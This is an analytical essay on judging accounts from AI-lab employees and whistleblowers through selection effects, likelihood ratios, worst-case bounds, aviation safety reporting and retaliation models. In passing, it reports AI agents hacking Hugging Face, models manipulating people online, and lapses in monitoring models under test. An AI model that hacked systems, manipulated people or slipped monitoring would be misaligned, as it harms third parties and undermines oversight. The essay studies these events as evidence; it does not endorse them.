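Selection weakens an account of a particular event much less. Suppose that 20 employees saw a model released without a required test, and that each has a 2% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one does is 33%. If the test did take place, someone might still invent the story or misremember, but the company could easily use its records to disprove an account that names the model and the date, so suppose the chance of such a false account is 0.1%. The likelihood ratio is then about 330. This ratio needs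 no adjustment for the fact that the witness volunteered, because the 33% already reflects the low chance that each witness reports.

Suppose the same employee also says that most people at the laboratory feel safety comes second. Critics tend to know other critics, so an employee might sincerely say this whether 20% or 70% of the staff agreed. If 60% of critical speakers would say it when it is true and 40% when it is false, the likelihood ratio is 1.5. The claim is also harder to check. The employee could improve it by being more specific, for example by saying that 14 of the 18 people at a meeting in March had asked for a delay.

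Even a proven event is weaker evidence of a laboratory's habits if the speaker picked it out from many. Suppose a careful laboratory skips a required test in 2% of releases and a careless one in 20%. If an outsider chose one release at random, a skipped test would be 10 times as likely at the careless laboratory. But if an employee looks back over 50 releases and reports the worst, the chance of finding at least one skipped test is 64% at the careful laboratory and nearly 100% at the careless one, a ratio of only about 1.6. With five releases to choose from, the ratio would be about 7. A single bad episode is therefore better evidence about something a laboratory does rarely, such as releasing a flagship model, than about something it does every week.

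These differences are matters of degree. *Discrimination-Conduciveness and Observation Selection Effects* proposes measuring a selection effect by how much a change in the way people gather observations affects how well those observations distinguish between hypotheses. By that standard, the same volunteer's account can be nearly useless for estimating staff opinion but very good evidence that a release went out untested.

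### What to make of a vague account

The "Right to Warn" letter appeared in June 2024 with 13 signatories. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, written the same day, complained that the signatories offered few details. Kokotajlo, an organizer of the letter, made only one specific complaint in the accompanying New York Times article. He said "some employees believed" Microsoft had released a new version of GPT-4 in its search engine Bing without proper testing. Microsoft denied it at the time.

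The charges may have been thin because, as the letter itself said, employees had signed confidentiality agreements that stopped them from saying more. To use made-up numbers, suppose that a critic who knows of a serious incident and is free to talk describes it 60% of the time and otherwise speaks only in general terms. A critic who knows of no such incident can only speak in general terms. A vague account then has a likelihood ratio of 0.4 for the claim that the speaker knows of a serious incident, so it should make the reader doubt that claim more. If a confidentiality agreement lowers the 60% to 5%, the ratio is 0.95, and a vague account should barely change the reader's judgment.

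The same logic applies to any source expected to lead with its best material. *Filtered data for a belief can rationally push you away* notes that weak arguments from a selective source can justify moving toward the opposite view, since they suggest that the source had nothing better. Yudkowsky adds, in a comment below his essay, that when a one-sided advocate stops talking, the listener learns that there are no more points to come.

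Platformer predicted that the letter would be a Rorschach test, with people already worried about AI seeing welcome evidence of concern inside the laboratories and skeptics seeing more warnings without proof. In the example above, the skeptics are right to lower their estimate if the signatories were free to talk, and should hardly change it if they were not. The lack of detail does not support the view that something terrible must be hidden in either case, because an agreement can only explain why a speaker gives no evidence.

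Mrinank Sharma's resignation letter of February 2026 is a harder case. He headed a safeguards research team, so he was well placed to see how Anthropic handled hazards. *A 'World in Peril'* (Hawley, 2026) reproduces the full letter. In it, Sharma wrote that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". He had seen this in himself, in wider society and in the organization, "where we constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". He named no decision, date, product or person. He praised colleagues' integrity and "the considerable kindness that pervades our culture", and said he hoped to study poetry.

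Nobody could check the letter's criticism of Anthropic, and its checkable claims are mostly favorable to the company. Sharma wrote that he had developed defenses against AI-assisted bioterrorism and helped put them into use, written one of the first AI safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough), and worked on internal transparency.

News outlets made the criticism more definite than it was. The Decoder's *Anthropic's head of Safeguards Research warns of declining company values on departure* described a company drifting away from its founding principles. Sharma had written that there were pressures throughout his time there, but he did not claim that they had grown worse. Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning ‘world is in peril’* (2026) applied his words about pressure to the safety team, although he had written about the whole organization. A reader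 relying on either report would be weighing claims that Sharma did not make.

A thoughtful person might write a letter like Mrinank Sharma's on leaving either a careless laboratory or a careful one under commercial pressure, so its likelihood ratio for "careless" is probably close to 1. Ethan Perez, a safety leader at Anthropic, called Sharma's work "critical" to the safety of Anthropic and other laboratories, according to Eastern Eye's *AI safety chief Mrinank Sharma quits Anthropic to study poetry*. That is a reason to take Sharma seriously as a witness, and a detailed account from him would carry a lot of weight, but the remarks in his letter are general. Whether the lack of detail is reassuring depends on whether he knew of incidents and felt free to describe them, and the letter doesn't establish either.

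### Dismissing accounts and double-counting them

A fact can be true even if someone chose which facts to tell, so an author's choice to speak is not enough reason to dismiss an account, as some readers do. Every whistleblower chooses to speak, and those readers would also have had to dismiss the Meta employee whose leaked document the company confirmed. Yudkowsky warns against using the idea of filtered evidence as an all-purpose excuse to ignore unwelcome arguments.

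A reader is justified in dismissing an account only if the speaker would have been about as likely to give it if it were false. This is true of a campaigner who accuses every laboratory of recklessness after every release, so the accusation has a likelihood ratio near 1. If a researcher would resign in protest from 30% of careless laboratories and 3% of careful ones, the resignation has a ratio of 10, even though resigning is just as voluntary as campaigning. To dismiss an account, a reader needs some evidence that the speaker is more like the campaigner, such as a record of making the same charge when it turned out to be wrong.

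The opposite error is to treat each account as further proof of the same general claim, without considering how many people would have spoken anyway. A reader who remembers that critics are five times as common at careless laboratories might multiply the odds by five for each critic. After one critic in a year, that reader would favor "careless" by 5 to 1, when the correct figure in the first table is 596 to 1 for "careful".

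One account can also prompt another. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Days later, Joe Benton (2026) wrote in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that Coxon's resignation had made him want to say more about his own departure. Benton had left two weeks before he published the post, so he decided to leave before Coxon resigned, but the timing of his explanation was not independent of Coxon's resignation.

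Even a small chance of such a chain reaction greatly weakens the evidence from a count. Suppose that in one year out of ten a famous resignation makes critics at either kind of laboratory five times as likely to speak. A careful laboratory then has about a 1.3% chance of producing exactly ten critics, nearly all of it from those unusual years, and a careless one has about an 11.3% chance. The likelihood ratio falls from 3,276 to about 9, which raises the reader's probability that the laboratory is careless from 25% to 75%, instead of to 99.9%. Because witnesses may influence one another, ten accounts rarely provide ten times as much evidence as one.

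Benton's post also shows why a reader should separate new facts from known ones. He cited hundreds of OpenAI agents hacking the AI company Hugging Face and Anthropic models manipulating people online. Both examples are specific, but he linked to public reports of them by METR, an independent evaluator, and by Anthropic, so his mention adds no evidence that they happened. The post also gives his judgment, as a former safety researcher, of what they mean, including his view that Anthropic had avoided a more severe incident partly by luck.

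Accounts that are counted together can support different claims. In *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Lichtenberg (2026) counted Coxon's as at least the fifth notable safety-motivated exit or mass statement since 2023. The earlier ones included Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google to speak about AI risk, the departures of Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike from OpenAI, and a letter in which more than 1,100 employees of several companies asked for government help in pacing AI development. Leike was describing one company's safety culture when he wrote that at OpenAI it had "taken a backseat to shiny products". The 1,100 signatories were asking for a policy, and someone at a very careful laboratory could have signed their letter. In December 2026, EconoTimes' *Former Anthropic Researcher Says AI Safety May Require Trust Among Rival Labs* reported on a letter from Shaya Zarkesh to former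 colleagues, which argued that Anthropic's own standards might have little influence on rivals who did not trust it. That is a criticism of the company's strategy, and it would be a mistake to count it as evidence that the company is careless.

Audience size is no better a measure. Coxon's post had more than 100 million views within days, compared with 6.1 million for Leike's very similar post in 2024. Lichtenberg connects the difference to public anger about data centers and to what the scholars Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, and repetition gives no new evidence to anyone who has already read the original account.

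### When nobody knows the speaking rates

No outsider has measured how often employees speak at a careful or a careless laboratory. The ratio of 3,276 is therefore certainly invented, and a critic could say the same of the method's other ratios. Varying the assumed rates shows whether a conclusion depends on them. The table gives the likelihood ratio for exactly ten critical speakers in a year, for different numbers that each kind of laboratory might be expected to produce.

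| Expected if careful | 5 expected if careless | 10 expected if careless | 20 expected if careless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 179,000 | 1.2 million | 57,000 |
| 2 | 475 | 3,276 | 152 |
| 5 | 1 | 6.9 | 0.3 |
| 10 | 0.14 | 1 | 0.05 |

Ten critics are strong evidence of carelessness throughout the first two rows. In the last two, they range from modest evidence of carelessness to fairly strong evidence of care. A reader who found all the rows equally plausible, and all the columns too, could average the probabilities before dividing, which would give a ratio of only about 1.4. The count would justify a firm conclusion if there were reason to believe that a careful laboratory of the same size would produce no more than about two critics a year. Records from comparable organizations might supply that reason if their employees faced similarly serious consequences for speaking.

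Throughout the table, the fact that somebody has criticized the laboratory is weak evidence, with a likelihood ratio between 0.99 and 1.6. As long as a careful laboratory would produce at least one critic a year on average, the reader learns very little from the existence of a critic.

An account of a specific event also remains strong evidence when the speaking rate is uncertain. In the example of the missing test, the chance that each of the 20 witnesses would speak was 2%. If it were 0.5%, the likelihood ratio would be about 95, and if it were 10%, about 880. Across that twentyfold range, a reader who began at 25% would end between 97% and 99.7%. The probability of a false account matters more. If it were 5% instead of 0.1%, perhaps because the speaker gave no date and the company kept no records, the ratios would fall to about 2 and 18. Checking the details of an account is therefore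 usually more useful than estimating how likely employees are to speak.

When the selection rule is completely unknown, the evidence may support only a range of probabilities. *Updating beliefs with incomplete observations* applies this to a Monty Hall host who must open an empty door but might have any habit when he can choose between two. Suppose the contestant picks door 1 and the host opens door 2. If he opens door 2 whenever he can, the prize is equally likely to be behind door 1 or door 3. If he avoids door 2 whenever he can, the prize must be behind door 3. The chance that the contestant's first choice was right is therefore anywhere from zero to one-half. Switching is never worse than staying, but under the first habit it is no better.

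Someone who has to act on a single probability can instead prepare for the worst case. *Robust Probability Updating* (2015) treats the unknown selection rule as an opponent in a game and chooses the probabilities that minimize the largest possible expected loss. This works even if nobody is trying to mislead the reader. The right probability then depends partly on which error would be worse, so a regulator deciding whether to inspect a laboratory and an engineer deciding whether to join it could reasonably choose different probabilities after reading the same ten accounts.

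## What can be concluded without knowing why people spoke

Without knowing why some employees spoke and others kept quiet, a reader can still work out the lowest and highest possible share of critics. At the laboratory in the earlier examples, 10 critical and 4 favorable employees spoke from a staff of 1,000. At least 10 employees are therefore critical, and at most 996 are, since 4 have said they are not. This puts the share of critics between 1% and 99.6%.

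The economist Charles Manski first derived limits of this kind in 1990, and economists call them worst-case bounds. They follow from splitting the staff into two groups:

critical share of staff = (critical share of those heard × share heard) + (critical share of the silent × share silent)

An outsider can count everything on the right-hand side except the critical share of the silent staff. *Mostly Unidentified?* (2019), a blog post on econometrics, explains Manski's solution, which is to substitute the lowest possible value for the missing quantity and then the highest. For a share, these are 0 and 1. If none of the silent staff are critical, the critical share of all staff is 0.714 × 0.014, or 1%. If all of them are, adding their 98.6% brings the total to 99.6%.

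The gap between the two bounds equals the share of staff who stay silent. If a questionnaire goes to all 1,000 employees, 600 answer and 240 of those are critical, the bounds are 24% and 64%, because the 400 who did not answer could all be satisfied or all be critical. The number of speakers matters only as a share of the staff. A laboratory with 10,000 staff and 140 speakers, split in the same proportions as the original 14, would have the same bounds of 1% and 99.6%. *Partial Identification*, an online tutorial, describes the belief that a larger sample narrows such bounds as the main misconception about them.

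Even worst-case bounds depend on assumptions. Manski (2003) wrote in *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions* that inference always requires assumptions about the population and the sampling process. Here the outsider assumes that the staff count is right, that all 14 speakers belong to the staff, and that each one's opinion is clear. If 2 of the 10 critics had never worked at the laboratory, the lower bound would fall to 0.8%. If the questionnaire had gone to a random sample of employees instead of everyone, the margin of error would widen the range at both ends.

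### What each assumption buys

An outsider who knows something about the silent staff can narrow the range. The table shows how different assumptions change the range for the survey with 600 answers.

| Assumption about the 400 who did not answer | Critical share of all staff |
|---|---|
| None | 24% to 64% |
| Between 20% and 60% of them are critical | 32% to 48% |
| They are no more critical than those who answered | 24% to 40% |
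| They are no less critical than those who answered | 40% to 64% |
| They are exactly as critical as those who answered | 40% |

The third row would be reasonable if unhappy employees had welcomed the chance to complain and contented ones had deleted the email. The fourth would be reasonable if critics had kept quiet for fear that managers could trace their answers. A newspaper that reports "40% of staff are critical" makes the assumption in the last row, usually without mentioning it.

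The same assumptions narrow the range much less for the 14 speakers. If the silent staff are no more critical than the speakers, the critical share is between 1% and 71%. Many readers would accept that assumption, since people with complaints have more reason to talk, but it still leaves a range of 70 percentage points. If the silent staff are no less critical, the share is between 71% and 99.6%.

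A researcher who makes stronger assumptions gets a sharper answer, but other people have less reason to believe it. Manski calls this trade-off the Law of Decreasing Credibility in *Econometrics for credible policy choice under uncertainty*. *Inference with imputed data* adds that there is no panacea for missing data, because an assumption that is credible in one setting may not be in another. For example, it would be easier to believe that fear did not affect employees' survey answers if an outside firm had collected them on paper than if managers had sent the survey through company accounts.

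New data can sometimes replace an assumption. Suppose that 200 of the 400 missing employees answer after a reminder, and 50 of them are critical. The laboratory now has 290 known critics and 200 people still silent, so between 29% and 49% of the staff are critical. This shows that critics are fewer than half the staff without assuming anything about what the remaining 200 think.

### Finding the point where a conclusion flips

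Readers often have a rough idea of how much likelier critics are to speak than other staff, even if they can't give an exact figure. They can then try a range of speaking ratios. By the odds rule, dividing the odds among speakers by the speaking ratio gives the odds among staff. The odds among the 14 speakers are 10 to 4, or 2.5, so

critical share of staff = 2.5 / (2.5 + speaking ratio)

| Speaking ratio | Implied critical share |
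|---|---|
| 1 | 71% |
| 2 | 56% |
| 5 | 33% |
| 10 | 20% |
| 20 | 11% |

Someone who is confident that the ratio is between 2 and 10 can conclude that 20% to 56% of the staff are critical. This range is much narrower than the worst-case bounds, but it is only as reliable as the reasons for choosing 2 and 10.

It is often easier to start with a conclusion and ask what ratio of speaking rates would overturn it. That ratio is the odds among speakers divided by the odds at the conclusion's threshold. "Most staff are critical" has a threshold of one half, or odds of 1, so it holds only if critics are less than 2.5 times as likely to speak as their colleagues. "More than a quarter are critical" has threshold odds of 1 to 3 and holds below a ratio of 7.5. "More than a tenth are critical" holds below 22.5. People who disagree about whether most staff are critical can therefore discuss whether the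 ratio is above 2.5 instead of whether the speakers are sincere.

The 2.5 figure is imprecise because so few employees spoke. If one fewer favorable employee had spoken, the split would have been 10 to 3 and the majority claim would have held up to a ratio of 3.3. If two more favorable employees had spoken, it would have held only up to 1.7.

In the survey, 40% of the employees who answered were critical. For half the staff to be critical, 260 of the 400 who did not answer, or 65%, would have to be critical too. A reader who knows how the company treats dissent may have a view on whether that is plausible.

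The formula doesn't work when a reporter has heard only from critics. With 10 critics and no favorable speakers, it gives 100% at every ratio. The reader then has to guess what share of critics spoke, since 10 speakers could be 5% of 200 critics or 2% of 500. News stories about discontent rarely count satisfied employees, so readers often have only the number of critics who spoke.

### A floor without a rate

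Estimating how often something goes wrong from volunteers' accounts is even harder than estimating how many employees are worried. Aviation has dealt with this problem for decades. NASA runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which collects voluntary accounts of unsafe events from pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and others, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*.

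Each true report of a separate event raises the minimum number of events by one. If 24 pilots report 24 different near misses in a month, there were at least 24. But the reports set no upper limit. Unlike a share, which can't exceed 100%, the number of unreported near misses could be almost anything.

An analyst also can't safely infer a trend from the number of reports. Suppose pilots report 10% of 100 near misses in January and 30% of 80 in February. Reports rise from 10 to 24 even though near misses fall. Something like this may have happened in 2006, after a fatal accident in Kentucky in which pilots turned onto a runway too short for their aircraft to take off. Reports of wrong runway use then spiked, which the director of ASRS gave as an example of the system's volatility, according to *Aviation Safety* (2009), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal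 agencies for Congress. Pilots had a new reason to notice and report such mistakes, whether or not they were making more of them.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, lists other influences on who reports. Some people have never heard of ASRS, some groups are keener to report than others, and some pilots report to reduce their culpability after breaking a rule, although the FAA considers this less common than it used to be. The agency concludes that ASRS reports generally should not be used to work out distributions or trends but can be very effective for identifying hazards.

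If five employees each describe a different release that went out without a required safety test, there were at least five such releases. If they all describe the same release, there was at least one. To calculate how often the laboratory skips tests, a reader would also need to know how many releases there were in total and how many of the others someone checked for skipped tests.

### Asking pilots instead of waiting for them

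To fill the gap, NASA conceived a second system in 1997, the National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service (NAOMS). It was to interview a random sample of pilots, including those with nothing they particularly wanted to report. Interviewers asked about experiences rather than opinions. Each pilot was asked how many hours and flights they had flown in a recent period and how often they had experienced each of a long list of events, such as a bird strike or an engine failure. The hours and flights supplied the denominator that ASRS lacks.

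The team prepared the survey carefully. In a trial with about 600 airline pilots, 81% of those telephoned took part, compared with 70% of those mailed a questionnaire, so the team chose the telephone even though each interview cost $85 and each mailed questionnaire $67. To test pilots' memory, it asked five of them to list four weeks of takeoffs and landings, then compared the lists with their logbooks. The survey expert recommended asking about only the past week, but a week is too short to catch rare events, and the team settled on 60 days. To encourage honesty, interviewers did not ask for the date of an event or the aircraft involved, and the contractor stored pilots' answers separately from their names.

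By the end of 2004, the interviewers had completed 25,720 interviews with airline pilots. According to *Statement of Michael D. Griffin* (Griffin, 2007), by NASA's then administrator, the agency also surveyed about 5,000 general aviation pilots, who fly private and other non-airline aircraft, and spent $11.3 million in all.

Some of the early findings made sense. Pilots reported leaving the cockpit to deal with passengers about 800 times per 100,000 flight hours before the attacks of September 11, 2001, and about 300 times afterwards. The rate of reported bird strikes hardly changed. If pilots had simply become less willing to complain, both rates would probably have fallen.

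Other results were much harder to believe. In October 2007, after NASA refused to give the data to the Associated Press, Griffin told a congressional hearing that the survey implied nearly four times as many engine failures as the FAA had documented, a figure he called "not credible". It also implied that airliners were making four unscheduled landings a day because of unruly passengers, though he could recall two or three since 2001. Robert Dodd, the survey's principal investigator, said in his prepared testimony that the team had made an extraordinary effort to clean and validate the data, which were of good quality and ready for analysis. The House Committee on Science and Technology's *Aviation Safety* (2008), the record of the hearing, contains both statements.

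NASA had made the dispute worse by writing in its refusal letter that releasing the data could affect the airlines' commercial welfare and public confidence in them. Griffin disowned that sentence and promised to release what he could without identifying pilots or disclosing confidential commercial information. Separately, he doubted the survey's numbers. He noted that many of its estimates were far above the counts in ASRS, but this is to be expected because ASRS gives only a minimum. His comparison with documented engine failures was a more serious objection, as was his point that four diversions a day would be on the news every night.

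The inflated figures had several possible causes. Two pilots in one cockpit can both report the same bird strike, and an analyst who adds up their reports will count it twice. Typing errors can also distort the total, especially when an event is rare. Suppose, hypothetically, that 8,000 interviews contain 40 genuine engine failures, and that interviewers accidentally enter "12" instead of "0" for ten pilots. Errors in one interview in 800 would then raise the total to 160, four times the true number.

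The data did contain implausible numbers. The full assessment published by the National Academies found that 15% of pilots had reported flying more than 150 hours in the 60-day recall period, which is unlikely given the limits on pilots' working time. Some reported 400 to 600 hours. The interviewers were not aviation specialists and had few automatic checks to flag such answers. ASRS staff, by contrast, can contact the person who filed a report and ask what happened. Replacing volunteers with a random sample therefore solved the problem of self-selection but gave up this safeguard against inaccurate answers.

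It did not fully solve the first problem either. About 80% of the pilots whom interviewers reached and thought eligible completed the survey, but the team never located about 24% of the pilots in its sample. GAO put the response rate at 64% to 67%, and the team did not investigate whether the missing pilots differed from the rest. The sampling list was a greater weakness. Pilots could remove their names from it, and the team filtered it to find those likely to fly for airlines. That left about 36,000 names, though there were roughly 100,000 airline pilots. The sample had too many captains and too many pilots of the largest aircraft.

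Suppose that 10% of the respondents had experienced some event at least once. With a response rate of 67%, and ignoring sampling error, Manski's bounds put the true share among pilots on the list between 7% and 40%. Among all 100,000 airline pilots, the range is about 2% to 78%, because the answers represent at most 24% of them. Random selection from the list supports conclusions only about pilots on the list. An analyst could justify a much narrower range by showing that pilots on and off the list fly similar routes, but the team's own checks found that they differed.

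Pilots with nothing to report also took part in the survey, since most answers about rare events were zero. The high participation therefore doesn't establish Representative Brad Miller's conclusion that if 80% of pilots would voluntarily sit through a half-hour survey, they had something they wanted others to know, as reported in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *No Space for Aviation Safety at NASA*.

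Two official reviews in 2009 reached different but compatible verdicts, because GAO mainly judged the project's method and the National Research Council mainly judged its data. GAO called the project "a successful proof of concept" that would need better sampling before anyone repeated it. The Research Council's *An Assessment of NASA's National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service* (2009) recommended that nobody use the public data to calculate rates or trends. The Council saw the data only with details removed to protect pilots. It also accepted that well-run surveys can give valid rates of safety events, and that many of the biases would matter less for trends if they stayed constant over time.

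### Two dozen sources at two laboratories

In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, published by Axios on 24 November 2026, Mills (2026) reported that the two companies had internal models so powerful that "many employees" no longer thought it possible to release them safely. She attributed this to "more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates". Readers could easily mistake the story for a measure of staff opinion.

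With so many sources, the debates are very likely real. According to Mills, people were arguing about whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and whether to train new ones at all. Some insiders thought researchers could learn to control the models, while others wanted the companies to stop training. An OpenAI spokesperson told her that new safety requirements could slow releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that the company might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us", and mentioned delays to the early training of a recent model to allow for more security. As Mills quotes them, neither spokesperson disputed that the debates took place or said how many employees are worried.

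Besides the anonymous sources, at least one senior employee had voiced a similar concern publicly. In September, Anthropic's alignment lead wrote on X that development was quickly becoming too fast "for us to keep safe". He was writing about the pace of development, however, and not about whether particular models were safe to release.

Mills did not give the companies' headcounts, but in late 2026 Anthropic had about 5,300 employees and OpenAI had between 4,500 and 8,000, for a total of 9,800 to 13,300. If there were 25 sources, all current employees, they made up between 0.19% and 0.26% of the combined staff. "More than two dozen" would be an odd way to describe 36 or more people, so 35 is a sensible maximum, and 35 people would be at most 0.36% of the staff.

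The true share could easily be smaller, because someone described as familiar with a company's internal debates might be a former employee, a contractor, an investor or an outside researcher. Mills attributes the account of the debate over training to "sources inside and outside those companies". The complaint that executives are out of touch with the risks comes, she writes, from employees of "frontier AI" companies, a phrase that could include other laboratories. Even a source who works at OpenAI or Anthropic might have been describing colleagues' fears without sharing them.

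This last possibility also means the number of worried employees could be far larger than the number of sources. One source might know of 50 worried colleagues, or 20 sources might all have the same five people in mind. Without more detail, the worst-case bounds on the share of worried staff run from a small fraction of 1% to nearly 100%. "Many employees" may well be accurate, since most people would call 100 employees many, but 100 is only about 1% of 9,800.

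According to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*, Senator Brian Schatz called it indefensible to delay action when, in his view, the alarm was nearly universal. He may not have been thinking only of the companies' staff. The story is consistent with nearly all of the staff being alarmed, but also with 99% of them being unworried, and it gives no evidence for choosing between the two.

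To narrow the range, a reader has to guess what share of worried employees would talk to reporters. If all 25 sources were worried employees, and 1% of worried employees would talk to Axios, then 2,500 employees would be worried, about a quarter of a combined staff of 9,800. If 10% would talk, 250 would be worried, or under 3%. The speaking ratio does not help, because Mills did not report how many of the people she interviewed were unworried.

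She could have made the story much more informative by describing the group her sources came from. Only some employees have worked with the unreleased models. If 25 sources belonged to a group of 100 who had tested them, and all 25 thought the models unsafe to release, at least a quarter of the best-informed people would hold that view. In a group of 40, it would be at least 62%, a majority. These minimums hold regardless of why the sources spoke. "Most of the people who tested the models" would be a far stronger claim than "many employees", though a reporter may have to leave out such details to protect sources in a small team.

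### Whether wide bounds are any use

A range from 1% to 99.6% is close to useless as an estimate of how many employees are critical, but it shows which claims testimony can support by itself, as in this table for a laboratory of 1,000 people.

| Claim | What would prove it with no assumption about the silent staff |
|---|---|
| Some staff think the laboratory is careless | 1 employee who thinks so |
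| At least 1% think so | 10 employees who think so |
| Most think so | 501 employees who think so |
| Fewer than a tenth think so | 901 employees who don't |

Ten critics are enough to support the first two claims, but far too few to support the third. A company that dismisses its critics as a fringe is making the fourth claim, which needs the most evidence. Anyone who makes either of the last two claims from a few speakers is assuming something about the employees who haven't spoken.

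Hardly anyone would believe that all 986 silent employees were critics, or that none were. A reader who rejects these extremes must have some belief about the silent staff, and can state it. For example, if the reader assumes that no more than 60% of them are critical, the upper bound falls from 99.6% to 60%. Other people can then ask where the 60% came from, which they could not do when the reader only felt that the range was too wide.

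The bounds also help in deciding what evidence to collect next. Twelve more interviews at this laboratory would narrow the range by 1.2 percentage points, while a staff survey with a 60% response rate would narrow it by nearly 59 points.

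## What silence shows, and what changes in the cost of speaking reveal

When nobody at a laboratory has complained in public, it is tempting to conclude that there is nothing to complain about. Spelled out, this argument from silence has four premises:

1. If the laboratory had a serious safety problem, some of its staff would know.
2. At least one of them would say so publicly.
3. Outsiders would hear about it.
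4. Outsiders have heard nothing.

An outsider can check only the last premise directly. The others are matters of probability, and their probabilities multiply. Suppose that at a careless laboratory there is an 80% chance that somebody on the staff understands the problem, a 50% chance that one of those people is willing to speak, and a 75% chance that the account reaches the public. Outsiders then hear from a critic 30% of the time and hear nothing the other 70%. A careful laboratory might still produce a public critic 5% of the time, so outsiders would hear nothing 95% of the time. The likelihood ratio for silence is 0.95/0.70, or about 1.4 in favor of "careful". A reader who began with a 50% probability that the laboratory is careful would raise it to 58% after hearing nothing.

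Even if each of the three chances were 95%, a careless laboratory would stay silent 14% of the time. The ratio would be 6.7, which would still leave a 13% chance that the laboratory was careless.

The earlier ratio of 2,981 to 1 for a year without critics is based on the assumption that employees decide independently whether to speak. If the same contract or fear keeps everyone quiet, silence from 1,000 employees is hardly better evidence than silence from one.

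Some problems are invisible to most of the staff. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2009), Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied every reported fraud at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. They found that employees were among the groups that exposed fraud, and that access to information significantly affected who became a whistleblower. At a laboratory that restricts knowledge of its model designs to a few teams, most employees could not report a flaw in those designs.

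People who know of a problem may tell only their managers. Months before OpenAI's AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, two employees warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models in testing, according to a letter from twenty House Democrats that cites the New York Times. The letter is described in *Twenty House Democrats press OpenAI over fired safety researchers* (Constantin, 2026). Executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. If the account is right, an outsider looking for public warnings that spring would not have learned of this one.

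### When a company's own silence is bad news

Silence can be much stronger evidence when it comes from a company that could easily prove it was doing well. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately published the main result in 1981. Suppose ten laboratories have safety audits, each with a different score from 1 to 10. Each can publish its audit for free, nobody can fake one, and everyone knows the audits exist. If none of them published, readers would assume the average of 5.5 for each, so laboratories scoring 6 or more would gain by publishing. Readers would then assume the remaining five averaged 3, so those with 4 and 5 would publish too. The laboratory with 3 would publish next, then the one with 2. Only the laboratory with a score of 1 has no reason to publish, and its silence reveals its score.

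The process stops partway if publishing also harms the laboratory. If publishing an audit gave rivals information worth 2 points, the laboratories with scores of 6 to 10 would still publish. The one with 5 would net 3 points by publishing, but readers would credit it with 3 anyway if it stayed silent, so it has no reason to publish. Five laboratories stay silent, and readers can't tell the mediocre one from the worst.

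An employee's silence is even further from the conditions that Grossman and Milgrom assumed. Employees can lose their jobs for speaking, they often can't prove what they say without taking confidential documents, and outsiders don't know what they have seen. Grossman and Milgrom's result is therefore of little use for interpreting employees' silence, but it is useful for judging companies that withhold evidence they could easily release.

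Some recent audit terms make a refusal easier to notice. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including Apollo Research, which will test whether models could secretly work against their developers. Apollo cannot publish a finding based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. The terms quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* allow Apollo to say so if OpenAI declines. A refusal to attest to a finding that would reveal no trade secret would be informative, because attesting would do OpenAI little harm beyond embarrassment.

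### Reports under threat of retaliation

*Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2014) models what happens when the person under suspicion can punish the person who reports. A principal wants to stop misconduct but can't see it, an agent decides whether to misbehave, and a monitor sees what the agent does and sends the principal a message. At a laboratory, these could be the board, a manager and an employee on the manager's team.

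The board first commits to one probability of investigating if the employee complains and another if she doesn't. The manager then decides whether to misbehave and tells the employee what he will do to her if there is an investigation. He never sees her message, only whether the board investigates.

Investigating every complaint and nothing else would be the best policy if employees always told the truth, but it lets a manager threaten them into silence. Under this policy, an investigation proves to the manager that the employee complained, so he can threaten her with severe retaliation if the board investigates. She keeps quiet, he never has to carry out the threat, and the misconduct continues without being reported to the board.

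The paper uses a numerical example to show how to prevent this. The manager gains 5 points from misconduct and loses 10 if the board investigates him for it. He also loses 20 points for each point of harm he inflicts on the employee. She values an investigation at 4 points if she asked for it and at 1 if she did not. When the board investigates only complaints, he can silence her by threatening slightly more than 4 points of harm, and he loses nothing by doing so.

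In the model, the best policy with these numbers is to investigate 50% of complaints and about 5% of the managers whom nobody has accused. A guilty manager who leaves the employee alone now loses 50% of 10, or 5 points, on average. To silence her, he would have to threaten about 4.3 points of harm and punish her whenever the board investigated, even though she had said nothing. He would also lose about 5 points on average that way. Either way, he gains nothing from misconduct, so he behaves. The random investigations give the employee plausible deniability, because an investigation no longer shows that she complained.

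A newspaper can rarely describe a secret decision unless somebody has talked, so the company learns from a published story that it has a source to find. Employees have more cover when outside assessors routinely read the company's records, because a finding could have come from those records. Garbled surveys, which randomly record some "no" answers as "yes", provide similar protection.

Chassang and Padró i Miquel offer a suggestive case from Britain. Until 2004, the panel that reviews listed companies' accounts investigated only when it received a credible complaint. It then began investigating a significant number of companies each year regardless of complaints. Credible complaints rose from an average of 4 a year in 1999–2004 to 50 a year in 2005–2011. Chassang and Padró i Miquel acknowledge that other explanations are possible, but the earlier figure did not prove that British accounts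 were free of misreporting.

### What a change in reports can prove

In this model, reports made under a single policy cannot narrow down the level of hidden misconduct. Any level from 0% to 100% could produce any given complaint rate, with the right mixture of frightened, honest and malicious employees.

Comparing two policies can narrow the range if the board multiplies both investigation rates by the same number. Suppose it investigates 20% of managers with complaints and 2% of the others, then raises these rates to 60% and 6%. An investigation is ten times as likely after a complaint under either policy, so a manager can learn just as much from it about who complained. Unless he changes his conduct, his best threats and the employee's messages therefore stay the same. More frequent investigations can only discourage misconduct. If complaints fall from 30% of teams to 12%, at least 18%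 of managers must have stopped misbehaving, so at least 18% were guilty under the old policy and at most 82% are guilty under the new one.

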